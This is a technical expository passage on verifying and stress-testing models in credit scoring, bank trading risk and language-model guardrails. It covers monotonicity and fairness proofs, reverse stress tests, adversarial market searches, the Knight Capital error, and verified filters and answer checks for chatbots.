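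a + b − 3 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

A person with a = b = 0 has a score of 0. Raising either feature alone to 1 steadily raises the score to 1, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −1.

Neither verification method is fast on every network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that for ReLU networks, checking monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is as hard in the worst case as checking robustness. The ReLU result for monotonicity was not new, as Wurm acknowledges. The argument again turns a logic puzzle into a network. Let g(z) be a network that outputs zero for every z if the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 for some z if it has one. Then consider

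ReLU(g(z) − t), with t between 0 and 1

If g is always zero, so is this output. If g(z) is positive for some z, the output falls to zero as t rises, so it is not monotonic. A fast monotonicity check would therefore solve the puzzles quickly.

Equal worst-case difficulty helps lenders because they can use existing verifiers. But running times can differ, because a monotonicity proof for a credit score has to cover the whole range of applicants, not just small changes to one applicant.

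### Monotonic models on credit data

Liu and colleagues also train networks to pass the check. During training, they penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random points per step. Afterwards the solver checks the whole input range, and if the network fails, they make the penalty ten times as large and train again.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on about 490,000 Lending Club loans, using 28 features. The predicted risk had to rise with bankruptcies and with debt relative to income, and fall with credit score, income and length of employment. The resulting network was 65.2 percent accurate, compared with 62.1 to 65.1 percent for the other monotonic methods, so it barely beat the best of them. The comparison did not include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity reduced accuracy.

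Verification took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores for networks with 100 units in the first layer. An exact solution becomes impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues therefore prove that each pair of layers is monotonic on its own. This is enough because a chain of increasing functions is increasing. However, some monotonic networks would fail this stricter test.

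Chen and Ye do compare monotonic and unconstrained models. Their model is additive, which means that it gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The slope with respect to one feature then depends only on that feature, so the check covers separate curves instead of every combination of features. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The second dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has about 121,000 borrowers.

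| Model | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Additive network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Monotonic additive network | 79.2% | 80.0% |

Requiring monotonicity did not visibly hurt performance here. The 0.3-point gain on the Taiwan data may be chance, since it comes from a single random split. The ordinary network was also very small, with one hidden layer of two units, so the table does not show that a monotonic model can match the best unconstrained one. The ordinary network did 1.1 points worse on Give Me Some Credit without the borrower's age, which Chen and Ye left out to avoid discrimination.

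Chen and Ye also noticed a second kind of monotonicity that earlier work often ignored. A payment 60 to 89 days late should raise the risk score more than one 30 to 59 days late. The unconstrained additive model passed the usual check for each feature but reversed this order, so a borrower who was already 30 days late could lower their risk score by waiting another month. A verifier would report such a model as monotonic unless the property it checked included this comparison.

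Even the constrained model met the monotonicity requirement only in a weak sense, since the requirement prevents risk from falling but does not make it rise. The model's risk curve for Taiwan was almost flat for delays longer than two months, which Chen and Ye consider wrong.

Their check also falls short of a proof, because it measures the slope only at evenly spaced points and could miss a short dip between them. Polo-Molina and colleagues show how to close such gaps with a limit L on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope at a point is s, it must stay positive within a distance of s/L. If s is 0.5 at every point and L is 10, each point covers 0.05 on either side, so a dozen points could cover a curve from 0 to 1. Where the curve is nearly flat, s is close to zero and the method needs many more points. The method works for smooth networks such as Chen and Ye's, but not for ReLU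 networks, because their slope jumps when a unit switches on or off, so no limit L exists. The number of points can also grow very quickly with the number of features the slope depends on, although additive models avoid this growth.

### Changing only the protected attribute

For a single applicant and an attribute with two values, a lender can check counterfactual fairness without a verifier by running the network on both versions of the application and comparing the decisions. Verification becomes useful when the other features can vary too.

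Tumlin and colleagues include a fairness method, FairNNV, in the verification tool NNV3. They tested it on the Adult Census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. This is income data, not lending data, and the networks are tiny. One has hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the other has a single hidden layer of 50. The table shows the share of inputs for which FairNNV proved that the prediction could not change:

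| Allowed change in other features | 16 + 8 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

The time per input for the network with 50 units rose from 0.72 seconds in the first row to 98.7 seconds in the last.

The low figures in the last row may not indicate unfairness. If features run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 could mean a difference of several years in age and several hours in the working week at once. A sensible model may predict different incomes for two people who differ that much. Any model that sorts people into two classes also has a boundary between them, and people close to it will fail the test. The first row is more worrying because only the protected attribute changes there, and between 11 and 13 percent of inputs still had no proof.

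*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) checks whole ranges of applicants instead of individuals. It joins two copies of a network, as in the monotonicity check, and searches for two people who differ only in the protected attribute but receive different decisions. It divides the possible applicants into parts, one for each combination of categories such as occupation, and reports the share of parts without a counterexample.

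On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, a network trained the ordinary way passed in 14.81 percent of the parts. Adding a penalty for unequal treatment raised this to 92.59 percent but reduced accuracy from 75.30 to 72.66 percent, which is about eight more errors in a test set of 300 people. A network that approved everyone would pass in every part, so Khedr and Shoukry also checked the share of positive decisions, which rose only from 79 to 83 percent. Their fairness percentages count every part equally, however few real applicants belong to it, so they do not measure how many people the network treats fairly.

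Checking only the people in a dataset can miss unfair treatment. In one test on the Adult data, the verifier found no unfair treatment near any person in the training data, but only 66 percent of the parts were free of counterexamples.

Khedr and Shoukry also tried a broader property, which allows numbers such as age to differ slightly between the two people. If people aged 30 and 32 must receive the same decision, and so must people aged 32 and 34, then repeating this step means that people aged 30 and 60 must as well. A network that satisfies the property everywhere must therefore ignore all such numbers. One of their networks passed in every part of the Adult data, so within each part its decision cannot depend on age or working hours. It was still 82.34 percent accurate, compared with 84.55 percent after ordinary training, presumably because categories such as education carry much of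 the information. It would be more useful to require similar scores for similar people instead of identical decisions, and a Lipschitz limit can guarantee this.

### When a postcode stands in for race

The easiest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to leave the protected attribute out of the network's inputs. Changing the attribute then cannot change the decision, so the proof is trivial. But other features can act as proxies for it, such as the postcode of an African-American neighbourhood (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*).

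Suppose 80 percent of group A's applicants and 20 percent of group B's live in one postcode, and a network approves everyone who applies from there and rejects everyone else. It approves 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, although it doesn't receive the group as an input and passes the counterfactual test for every applicant. A stronger proof of the same property would not prevent this disparity, because the property allows it.

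Group-fairness verification uses a different property. It requires the approval rates of the two groups to differ by no more than a chosen limit ξ:

|P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)| ≤ ξ

These rates depend on who applies. If 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B lived in the postcode, the gap for the same network would be 10 percentage points instead of 60. A verifier therefore needs a population model, which gives the probability of each combination of features within each group. If that model is wrong or out of date, so is the result.

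Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues calculate exactly which inputs a network approves and then estimate what share of each group has those inputs. One of their measures, net preference, applies the same approval rule to both groups, so any gap must come from features other than the protected one. In the postcode example, net preference would be 0.6. They found that randomly shuffling race in the training data reduced a network's direct use of race but was less effective against its use of proxies. Adding training examples in which the protected attribute had been changed reduced both.

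Their calculation works only for small problems. It divides the range of each continuous feature into bins, and 11 features with 10 bins each already give 100 billion combinations.

Sampling is much faster. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) estimates the approval rates from random inputs and gives a statistical guarantee on the result. Most of its checks took a few seconds. With a limit of 0.10 on the gap in approval rates between groups, a network trained on the German credit data passed for gender (0.027) but failed for age (0.168). Adjusting some of the network's weights reduced the age gap to 0.113, still above the limit.

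However, for the credit data they drew every feature independently and evenly across its range, which removes any link between a proxy and the protected attribute. In the postcode example, people from both groups would be equally likely to live in the approved postcode, so the gap would disappear and the network would pass. Their gender result is therefore not evidence that the network is free of proxies. The method can use a realistic distribution if someone supplies one.

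Some features that differ between groups, such as income, also help to predict repayment. Even an accurate measurement of the resulting gap does not show how much of it a lender should tolerate. The CFPB's new rule gives US lenders less legal reason to measure such gaps under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Proving monotonicity or building it in

A lender can avoid having to prove monotonicity by choosing a network that is monotonic by construction. The simplest design allows no negative weights between a monotonic feature and the output, so raising that feature can never lower the score. This guarantee still holds after the network is retrained, when a proof would have to be redone.

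The design also excludes many reasonable models. A ReLU network without negative weights can only bend upwards, so each further missed payment has to add at least as much risk as the one before. The corrected toy network is monotonic, but this design cannot represent it because the drop in slope from 2 to 0.5 requires a weight of −1.5.

Ruling out negative weights lowers accuracy more on some datasets than on others. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks without negative weights were 65.1 percent accurate on the Lending Club loans, against 65.2 percent for the networks with a proof. On COMPAS, the figures were 67.3 and 68.8 percent. One of the more flexible monotonic designs, built from interpolated grids called lattices, also reached 65.1 percent on the loans, but with more than three times as many parameters.

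Wurm considers monotonic designs a reasonable response to the difficulty of verification. They are probably the better starting point for a new model with a few dozen features, and Chen and Ye's results suggest that they need not be much less accurate. Proof is more useful for an existing network, or for one whose features interact in ways that an additive model cannot represent.

Many banks buy their models from outside suppliers and, according to the Federal Reserve's guidance, may not receive the underlying code or methods. The verifiers described here need the network's weights. A bank without the weights can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in missed payments or a protected attribute, but the results cover only the pairs it tries.

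## Trading and bank losses: searching for the likeliest damaging market

A bank can fail when thousands of its loans and investments lose value together. Regulators use stress tests to look for this danger. In a typical test, the regulator writes a scenario, such as a recession with a given fall in house prices, and each bank calculates how much it would lose. A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous loss and works back to a scenario that could cause it.

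The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse test with 110 banks and published the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). Each bank had to assume that its core capital ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) had dropped by at least 3 percentage points, then design a geopolitical scenario that would cause the drop. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict in which the Strait of Hormuz closed.

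A fixed scenario makes banks easier to compare, but it can miss the events that would hurt a particular bank most. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013) warn in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* that banks may also take more of the risks the scenario understates if they can predict which ones those are. If a reverse test reaches its target only with an implausibly severe scenario, the bank may be very safe, or its model may underestimate the effect of shocks.

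The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the likeliest. Researchers usually do look for the likeliest, an approach that *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) calls dominant. Glasserman and colleagues write the problem as

maximise f(z | L ≥ ℓ)

where z is the set of changes in prices and interest rates, f is their probability density, L is the loss and ℓ is the loss threshold. This is the AST problem with a single time step, and the failure event is a loss of at least ℓ.

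### The likeliest way to lose 10 million dollars

Suppose a bank holds $60 million of one share and $40 million of another. Their daily volatilities (the standard deviations of their returns) are 2 and 3 percent, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Assume also that returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Each holding then has a standard deviation of $1.2 million a day. The variance of the total is 1.2² + 1.2² + 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.32, so its standard deviation is about $2.08 million. A loss of $10 million is 4.8 standard deviations from the average.

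Many pairs of price falls add up to that loss. For fixed holdings and normal returns, Glasserman and colleagues give the likeliest as

z* = ℓ · Σc / (cᵀΣc)

Here c lists the holdings and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The variances are 0.0004 and 0.0009, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0003. The calculation has three steps:

- For the first share, Σc is 0.0004 × 60 + 0.0003 × 40 = 0.036. For the second, it is 0.0003 × 60 + 0.0009 × 40 = 0.054.
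- cᵀΣc is 60 × 0.036 + 40 × 0.054 = 4.32, the variance of the total.
- Multiplying 0.036 and 0.054 by 10/4.32 gives 0.083 and 0.125.

The likeliest way to lose $10 million is therefore a fall of 8.3 percent in the first share and 12.5 percent in the second. Each fall costs $5 million. The table compares this scenario with others by probability density:

| Fall in first share | Fall in second share | Loss | Density relative to the likeliest $10 million loss |
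|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 12.5% | $10 million | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | $10 million | 0.25 |
| 16.7% | 0% | $10 million | About 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8.3% | 0% | $5 million | 1 |
| 8.3% | 6.25% | $7.5 million | 18 |

The last two rows show a common mistake in hand-written scenarios, where one price moves and the others stay the same. When the first share falls by 8.3 percent, the second falls by 6.25 percent on average. Leaving the second unchanged makes the scenario less plausible and understates the loss. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) shows that a scenario is most plausible when the remaining factors are set to their expected values conditional on the stressed ones.

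Breuer and colleagues also run the search in reverse, fixing a region of plausible scenarios and looking for the worst loss inside it. In the example, both searches find the same scenario. The worst loss within 4.8 standard deviations is $10 million, caused by falls of 8.3 and 12.5 percent.

### Fat tails and changing holdings

If returns followed a normal distribution, the bank would lose $10 million or more on about one trading day in 1.3 million, or once in 5,300 years. Real markets have fat tails, so extreme returns are far more common than the normal distribution predicts. Glasserman and colleagues fitted a t distribution to weekly returns on six share indices from 1993 to 2011. A t distribution has fatter tails when its parameter ν is lower, and they estimated ν to be 5. If the bank's returns had tails of that shape, with the same volatilities and correlation as before, it would lose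 $10 million or more about once in five years.

The likeliest scenario stays the same because this t distribution ranks the scenarios in the same order. The formula can therefore give the right scenario even when the probability assigned to it is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

To avoid choosing a full model of returns, Glasserman and colleagues average the market changes over past periods in which the portfolio lost more than the threshold. They then multiply this average by (ν − 1)/ν, because fat tails make it more extreme than the likeliest scenario. With ν = 5 and a threshold of $10 million, the first share falls by an average of 10.6 percent in those periods and the second by 15.9 percent. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 8.5 and 12.7 percent, close to the exact answers.

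One test applied the method to a currency portfolio, half of it in British pounds and the rest split equally among four other currencies. The most likely scenario for a large monthly loss combined a 4.4 percent fall in the pound with a 1.0 percent rise in the yen, even though the portfolio held yen and would gain from that rise. In the data, the pound's biggest falls had coincided with rises in the yen. Someone writing a scenario by hand might well have made every currency fall.

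That result is based on the worst 5 percent of about 12 years of monthly data, or roughly seven months. In simulations with five market factors and ten large losses, regions meant to contain the true scenario 95 percent of the time contained it only 25 to 31 percent of the time. With 500 large losses, they contained it about 94 percent of the time. Glasserman and colleagues advise against relying on a single scenario.

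Later methods are designed for scarce data. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends the estimator to regions with few observations. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) presents a method that extrapolates from observed samples to more extreme ones while preserving the relative plausibility of different causes. In tests on two models of financial networks, the method worked even in some settings where rival methods generated no stressed samples.

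The formula also assumes that the holdings stay fixed, but a trading model changes them as prices move. Suppose a model holds $100 million of one stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent. If it never trades, the most likely way to lose $10 million in two days is a fall of 5 percent of the starting price each day. If it instead sells everything after any daily fall of 4 percent or more, the same two falls would cost it only $5 million.

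The most likely damaging market is now a fall of just under 4 percent, which doesn't trigger the sale, then a fall of just over 6 percent. This path is 78 percent as likely as the original, although the rule prevents about four in five losses of this size. A learned model can react to prices in far more complicated ways than this rule, so researchers have to use simulation to search for its weak points.

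### Markets that defeat learned models

Several studies search for damaging markets, though none of those described here uses AST by name. They differ from AST mainly in looking for the most harmful market within set limits instead of the harmful market most likely to occur.

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, studied a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The main risk for a market maker is holding many shares when the price moves against it. They trained one network to set the prices and a second, the adversary, to choose the market conditions. The adversary's reward equaled the market maker's loss.

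Before each run of 200 steps, the adversary chose six settings: the price trend, the usual rate of orders, how quickly trading drops off as the quoted price gets worse, two settings for how orders trigger further orders, and how far each trade moves the price. Yang and Xu then tested the market maker in 19 markets. The table shows its average result in the worst 10 percent of runs for two of them:

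| Training | Standard market | Extreme market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market only | 3.9 | −4.9 |
| Random settings | 9.4 | −1.4 |
| Adversary with three settings | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Adversary with six settings, plus a memory network | 14.6 | 10.7 |

Adversarial training helped most in the extreme market. However, only the last version had an LSTM, so its advantage may come partly from the LSTM's memory and not only from the search. The first version did worst even in the standard market, the only one it was trained on, which suggests that its training was inadequate.

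The extreme market also has five of its six settings each at an end of its allowed range, so it may be rare in practice. The random training drew its settings from distributions centred on the standard market, and AST could use those distributions to score how likely each damaging market is.

*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) takes a less adversarial approach, giving a trained market maker more training in the conditions where it does badly. This raised average profit and made profit less variable in two stress tests, and it worked better than training evenly across conditions.

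Other searches change individual price paths. In deep hedging, a bank that has sold an option (a contract whose payout depends on a share price) uses a neural network to decide how many shares to hold against the payout. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) attacked such a network with a form of gradient ascent, the method Pias and colleagues used on patients' records. The attack changed the prices on each path, and changed them more on paths where the loss was most sensitive to them. A limit δ controlled the typical size of the largest change on a path. The network's risk-adjusted loss rose from 1.93 without changes to 2.45 at δ = 0.1 and 8.07 at δ = 0.5.

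This limit measures distance, like the perturbation radius for images, and a price path can be close to a real one but very unlikely. Suppose a price typically moves by 1 a day. Raising it by 0.5 one day and lowering it by 0.5 the next changes each daily move by 1, although no price changes by more than 0.5. After 30 days of this, the path is typically about 3 million times less likely than the original.

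Training on the altered paths, or adversarial training, helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on new paths was 2.86, compared with 6.21 after ordinary training. With enough data, the average loss was about 1.95 for all versions. Another test by He and colleagues used the prices of five companies from 9 March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets. Adversarial training improved the result for all five when the training data came from one fixed market model, but for only three when the data already allowed for uncertainty about the model. With one price path per company, this is weak evidence either way.

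Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, let the adversary alter the paths and, within a second limit, reweight them so that those on which the network already loses heavily become more probable. They tested this in a simulated market whose trend and volatility drifted over eight periods, training on the first five and testing on the last two. In the final period, the average loss in the worst cases was 8.99 after ordinary training, 8.13 with reweighting, 7.81 with altered paths and 7.27 with both, while average profit hardly changed.

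The altered paths mostly had larger swings and similar final prices, like the zigzag in the example. Even after training on them, the network still had trouble with very volatile paths. The gains were also less consistent when the market models were fitted to real share prices. In those tests, the combined method beat ordinary training in six of ten comparisons and tied in three.

### Proofs about trading software

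Formal verification in this field has mostly dealt with ordinary software, such as the rules trading venues use to rank orders and the code that handles those orders. These proofs do not cover neural networks that choose trades.

A rule for ranking orders can look fair and still produce contradictory rankings. Suppose a venue puts the larger of two orders first if their sizes differ by more than 100 shares, and otherwise the earlier one. Orders A, B and C arrive in that sequence, for 100, 180 and 260 shares. A goes before B and B goes before C, because each arrived earlier and the sizes differ by only 80 shares. But C goes before A, because it is 160 shares larger. The three orders can't be put in a consistent queue, so which one trades first depends on how the program compares them. The property to prove is that, for any three orders, if A ranks before B and B before C, then A ranks before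 C. Engineers have used Imandra, the proof assistant behind the certified checker for Marabou's proofs, to analyse rules of this kind.

Order-handling code can do far more damage. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a software error that lost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to determine when this function should stop, but did not retest the function.

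In 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so on that server the flag started the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, and those servers then ran the old function too.

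A suitable property for the router is

e + o ≤ q

where q is the number of shares the customer ordered, e is the number already traded, and o is the number in orders still open. The router can preserve this by checking, before it sends an order for s more shares, that e + o + s ≤ q. A trade only moves shares from o to e, and a cancellation reduces o, so the property holds after every step. This is the same kind of induction as in the vancomycin proof.

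Verification in 2005 would have exposed the error in the old function, because e no longer increased after a trade. For example, given a customer order for 100 shares, the router would buy 100, still count zero, and buy 100 more. But a proof about the new code in 2012 would not have helped, because the eighth server was not running it. A separate check at the router's exit would have caught the error in either version, as long as it received correct counts. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this sort.

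Simpler precautions might also have prevented the loss. The SEC mentions retesting the function in 2005 and having a second person check the installation. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A reverse stress test that varied only market prices would have missed the problem, because the error could occur in ordinary market conditions.

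### When the past is a poor guide

Crises change the probabilities that these searches depend on. If the correlation in the two-share example rises to 0.9 and both volatilities double, a loss of $10 million happens about once every three months under the normal distribution, instead of once every 5,300 years. The most likely scenario stays the same in this example because the two holdings contribute equally to the risk, but it would change for most portfolios.

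Having plenty of data from calm years does not solve this problem. Glasserman and colleagues ranked US financial companies by how far their shares fell on the market's worst days between June 2006 and June 2007. The insurer AIG, later at the centre of the financial crisis, came only 100th. Statistical tests ranked nearly all the top 50 above AIG with high confidence. The tests measured the uncertainty from having few bad days, but could not detect a danger that had not yet affected share prices.

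As with AST, a bank can repeat the search under other assumptions, such as crisis volatilities and correlations, and prepare for the scenarios that keep appearing. It can also include scenarios with no precedent, but then people have to judge how plausible those are.

A harder problem is that trading changes the market. Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 percent. A search that replays past prices, or draws them from a fixed model, leaves out this effect.

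*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) tested a learned market maker in a simulated market that reacts to each order. Without a large rival, the market maker had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by variability) of 129, a figure inflated by scaling up five-minute runs. Against a trader steadily buying or selling a large block of shares, the ratio fell to about −96 or −92. This was an extreme test, because the rival traded nearly twice as much as the rest of the market. But a rival with about 5 percent of the volume still cut the ratio to 59 when buying and 4 when selling. Jafree and colleagues chose these rivals by hand, but a search could vary their size and timing.

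Firms with similar models can amplify one another's losses. Suppose every 1 percent fall in prices triggers enough selling by their models to push prices down another 0.5 percent, which triggers further sales. An initial 1 percent fall then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 percent. Outside shocks of 4.2 and 6.25 percent would then be enough to cost the bank in the example $10 million. If the bank estimated its volatilities before the other firms adopted these models, it would expect such a loss once in 5,300 years, but the loss would actually occur about once every six months.

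To include this effect, a simulator needs to model the other firms, whose strategies are usually secret. Regulators can see more of these strategies. After comparing the plans of its 110 banks, the ECB warned that many intended to respond to a crisis with similar actions, which may work less well if the banks all take them at once.

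## Language models: what can be proved when the model is too large

No verifier can prove that a modern language model, such as one behind a hospital's or bank's chatbot, never gives harmful advice. Researchers instead prove properties of smaller programs around the model, which screen the questions it receives, check its answers or limit its actions.

### Why verifiers cannot handle the whole model

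A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody could test them all, but that alone does not rule out a proof. The ACAS Xu networks have infinitely many inputs, and verifiers cover them by computing bounds on the output for whole ranges of inputs at once.

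Words don't form a continuous range as distances do, so no word lies halfway between "aspirin" and "insulin". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a verifier can cover a range of vectors. But most vectors in the range don't correspond to any text, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) acknowledges that proofs of this kind may have limited practical meaning for language.

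Size is another obstacle. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million parameters, while language models have billions. Some billion-parameter image classifiers have certificates, but they do not use attention, the operation that language models depend on.

Attention lets a model combine information from different tokens. It gives each token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

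weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of two uncertain quantities, whereas in an ordinary ReLU layer one factor in each product is fixed.

Suppose two tokens always have equal scores, anywhere from −1 to 1. Softmax then always gives each token a weight of 0.5. A verifier that keeps a separate range for each score has to allow for one being −1 and the other 1, so it can only bound each weight between 0.12 and 0.88.

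In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) derived the tightest limits possible when each score's range is treated separately. The worst case always puts each score at either the top or the bottom of its range. For K scores, that leaves 2ᴷ combinations, but they proved that only K + 1 need checking. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, divided into 16 patches, using these limits raised the share of images for which the proof succeeded from 20.3 to 77.8 percent at one perturbation radius. In a synthetic test, however, the share fell from 18 percent at 4 tokens to 0.7 percent at 16 and zero at 32. Tighter limits would have to use more information, such as how the scores vary together.

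Language models also generate their answers one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the program picks one, and the model runs again on the longer text. A 200-token answer is therefore a closed loop with 200 steps. If two tokens are plausible at each step, one prompt has about 10⁶⁰ possible answers.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) handles this loop by exploring only part of the tree of possible outputs. Suppose the explored branches that end in a forbidden output have a total probability of 2 percent, and those that end acceptably have 95 percent. The other 3 percent is unexplored, so the probability of a forbidden output is between 2 and 5 percent. This proves the range for a single input only, and the range is narrow only if a manageable number of branches holds most of the probability. That is more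 likely for short, structured outputs, such as the molecules in one of the paper's experiments, than for a page of medical advice.

Even a verifier that could handle the whole model would need a property to prove. For ACAS Xu, the property compares five scores. Good advice about chest pain has no agreed formula, and it depends on the patient and on how the patient will understand it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 121 works by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, notes that even fact-checking, a narrower task, has no formal specification.

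Researchers can specify some very simple behaviours. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only about closing quotation marks. The proof concerns a replacement component that the researchers built, not the mechanism GPT-2 itself uses.

### A verified filter in front of the model

A much smaller network can decide which questions reach the language model. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, propose a classifier that recognises medical questions and sends them to a tightly controlled, rule-based program. They prepare it for verification in four steps:

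- Take a medical question and generate rewordings by altering letters, altering words, and asking a language model to rephrase it.
- Use another network, such as Sentence-BERT, to turn each version into a vector.
- Draw the smallest box that contains all of these vectors, so that each coordinate runs from its lowest value to its highest.
- Try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as medical.

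The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this method. Its two small sentence classifiers accounted for nearly a third of the 2026 competition's problems. Each has 128 ReLU units and takes a vector of 30 numbers. One recognises medical questions, and the other recognises users asking whether they are talking to a robot. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes, proving the property for 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662, or 61 percent.

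A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not match the vector of any actual sentence, so a broken property does not show that the filter would miss a real question. A proved property holds only inside the box, and the next person's wording may fall outside it.

A rough calculation shows how easily a new rewording can fall outside the box. Suppose the box contains 17 vectors, one for the original question and 16 for its rewordings, and the new rewording comes from the same distribution. The probability that its first coordinate lies between the lowest and highest of the 17 is 16/18, or 89 percent. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the probability that all of them lie inside the box would be 0.889³⁰, or about 3 percent. Real coordinates may be related, which could raise this figure considerably. A larger box would include more rewordings, but Casadio and colleagues found that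 larger boxes are harder to verify.

For the best medical classifier, proofs succeeded for 73.5 percent of 989 boxes, and those boxes contained 70.6 percent of 15,530 rewordings. These appear to be the same rewordings that were used to draw the boxes, since 15,530 were also generated from the 989 original questions for that purpose. Coverage of new wordings could therefore be much lower.

Ordinary testing gives more information about performance on new questions. The same type of classifier caught 97 percent of the medical questions in a separate test set and 95 percent of their rewordings. Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chatbot far weaker than current models, caught 70 percent when instructed to refuse medical questions.

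A box can also contain sentences that do not belong there. One box for "are you a robot?" questions contained "You a chump". Such errors occurred in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for the robot questions and in none for the medical ones. In this kind of filter, the error only sends a harmless sentence to the rule-based program.

The proof starts from the vector, so it does not cover the network that produces it. That network has 22 million parameters in the version with the best medical results. The proof also does not cover the language model, which still answers every question the filter lets through.

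### Checking answers against written rules

Another approach is to check each answer after the model has written it. Suppose a bank waives a withdrawal fee only for customers who are at least 60 and have had their account for at least five years. As a logical rule, this is

waived → (age ≥ 60 and years ≥ 5)

A 61-year-old customer who opened an account three years ago asks about the fee, and the chatbot replies that the bank will waive it. A language model translates the exchange into age = 61, years = 3 and waived = true. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, finds that these three statements contradict the rule.

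The solver's reasoning can be sound even when the translation is wrong. If the program that translated the policy wrote "or" instead of "and", the solver would accept the chatbot's answer. It would also accept the answer if the translation put the account's age at five years.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI in finance, explains that the service uses a language model to translate written policies into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A June 2026 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, repeats the figure and names finance and healthcare among the intended users.

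This figure is about correct answers, so it does not measure how many wrong ones the checks catch. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker approves all of these and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Then about 99 percent of the approved answers are right, but the checker misses a fifth of the errors. "Up to" also means that 99 percent is the best case, not an average.

The figure also does not separate translation errors from other errors. Small error rates add up in long answers. If a model translates each statement correctly 99 percent of the time, it will get all of a 20-statement answer right only about 82 percent of the time, assuming the statements are independent. *CPUNeSy* (2026) calls single-attempt translation brittle and lists several systems that check and repair the result.

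Comparing the solver's verdict with the correct one does not catch every translation error. In the bank example, a translation that recorded the customer's age as 16 instead of 61 would still lead to the correct verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites a method for detecting such errors.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the checks' results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. According to the AWS documentation, the checks report problems but do not block answers, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

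The written rules can also be faulty. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tests ways of finding faults in 832 sets of clinical rules, 612 of which violate a stated safety property. For example, one rule blocks a dangerous drug combination, but a rule with higher priority allows it again. The table compares a solver with two language models and with 1,000 random tests per rule set:

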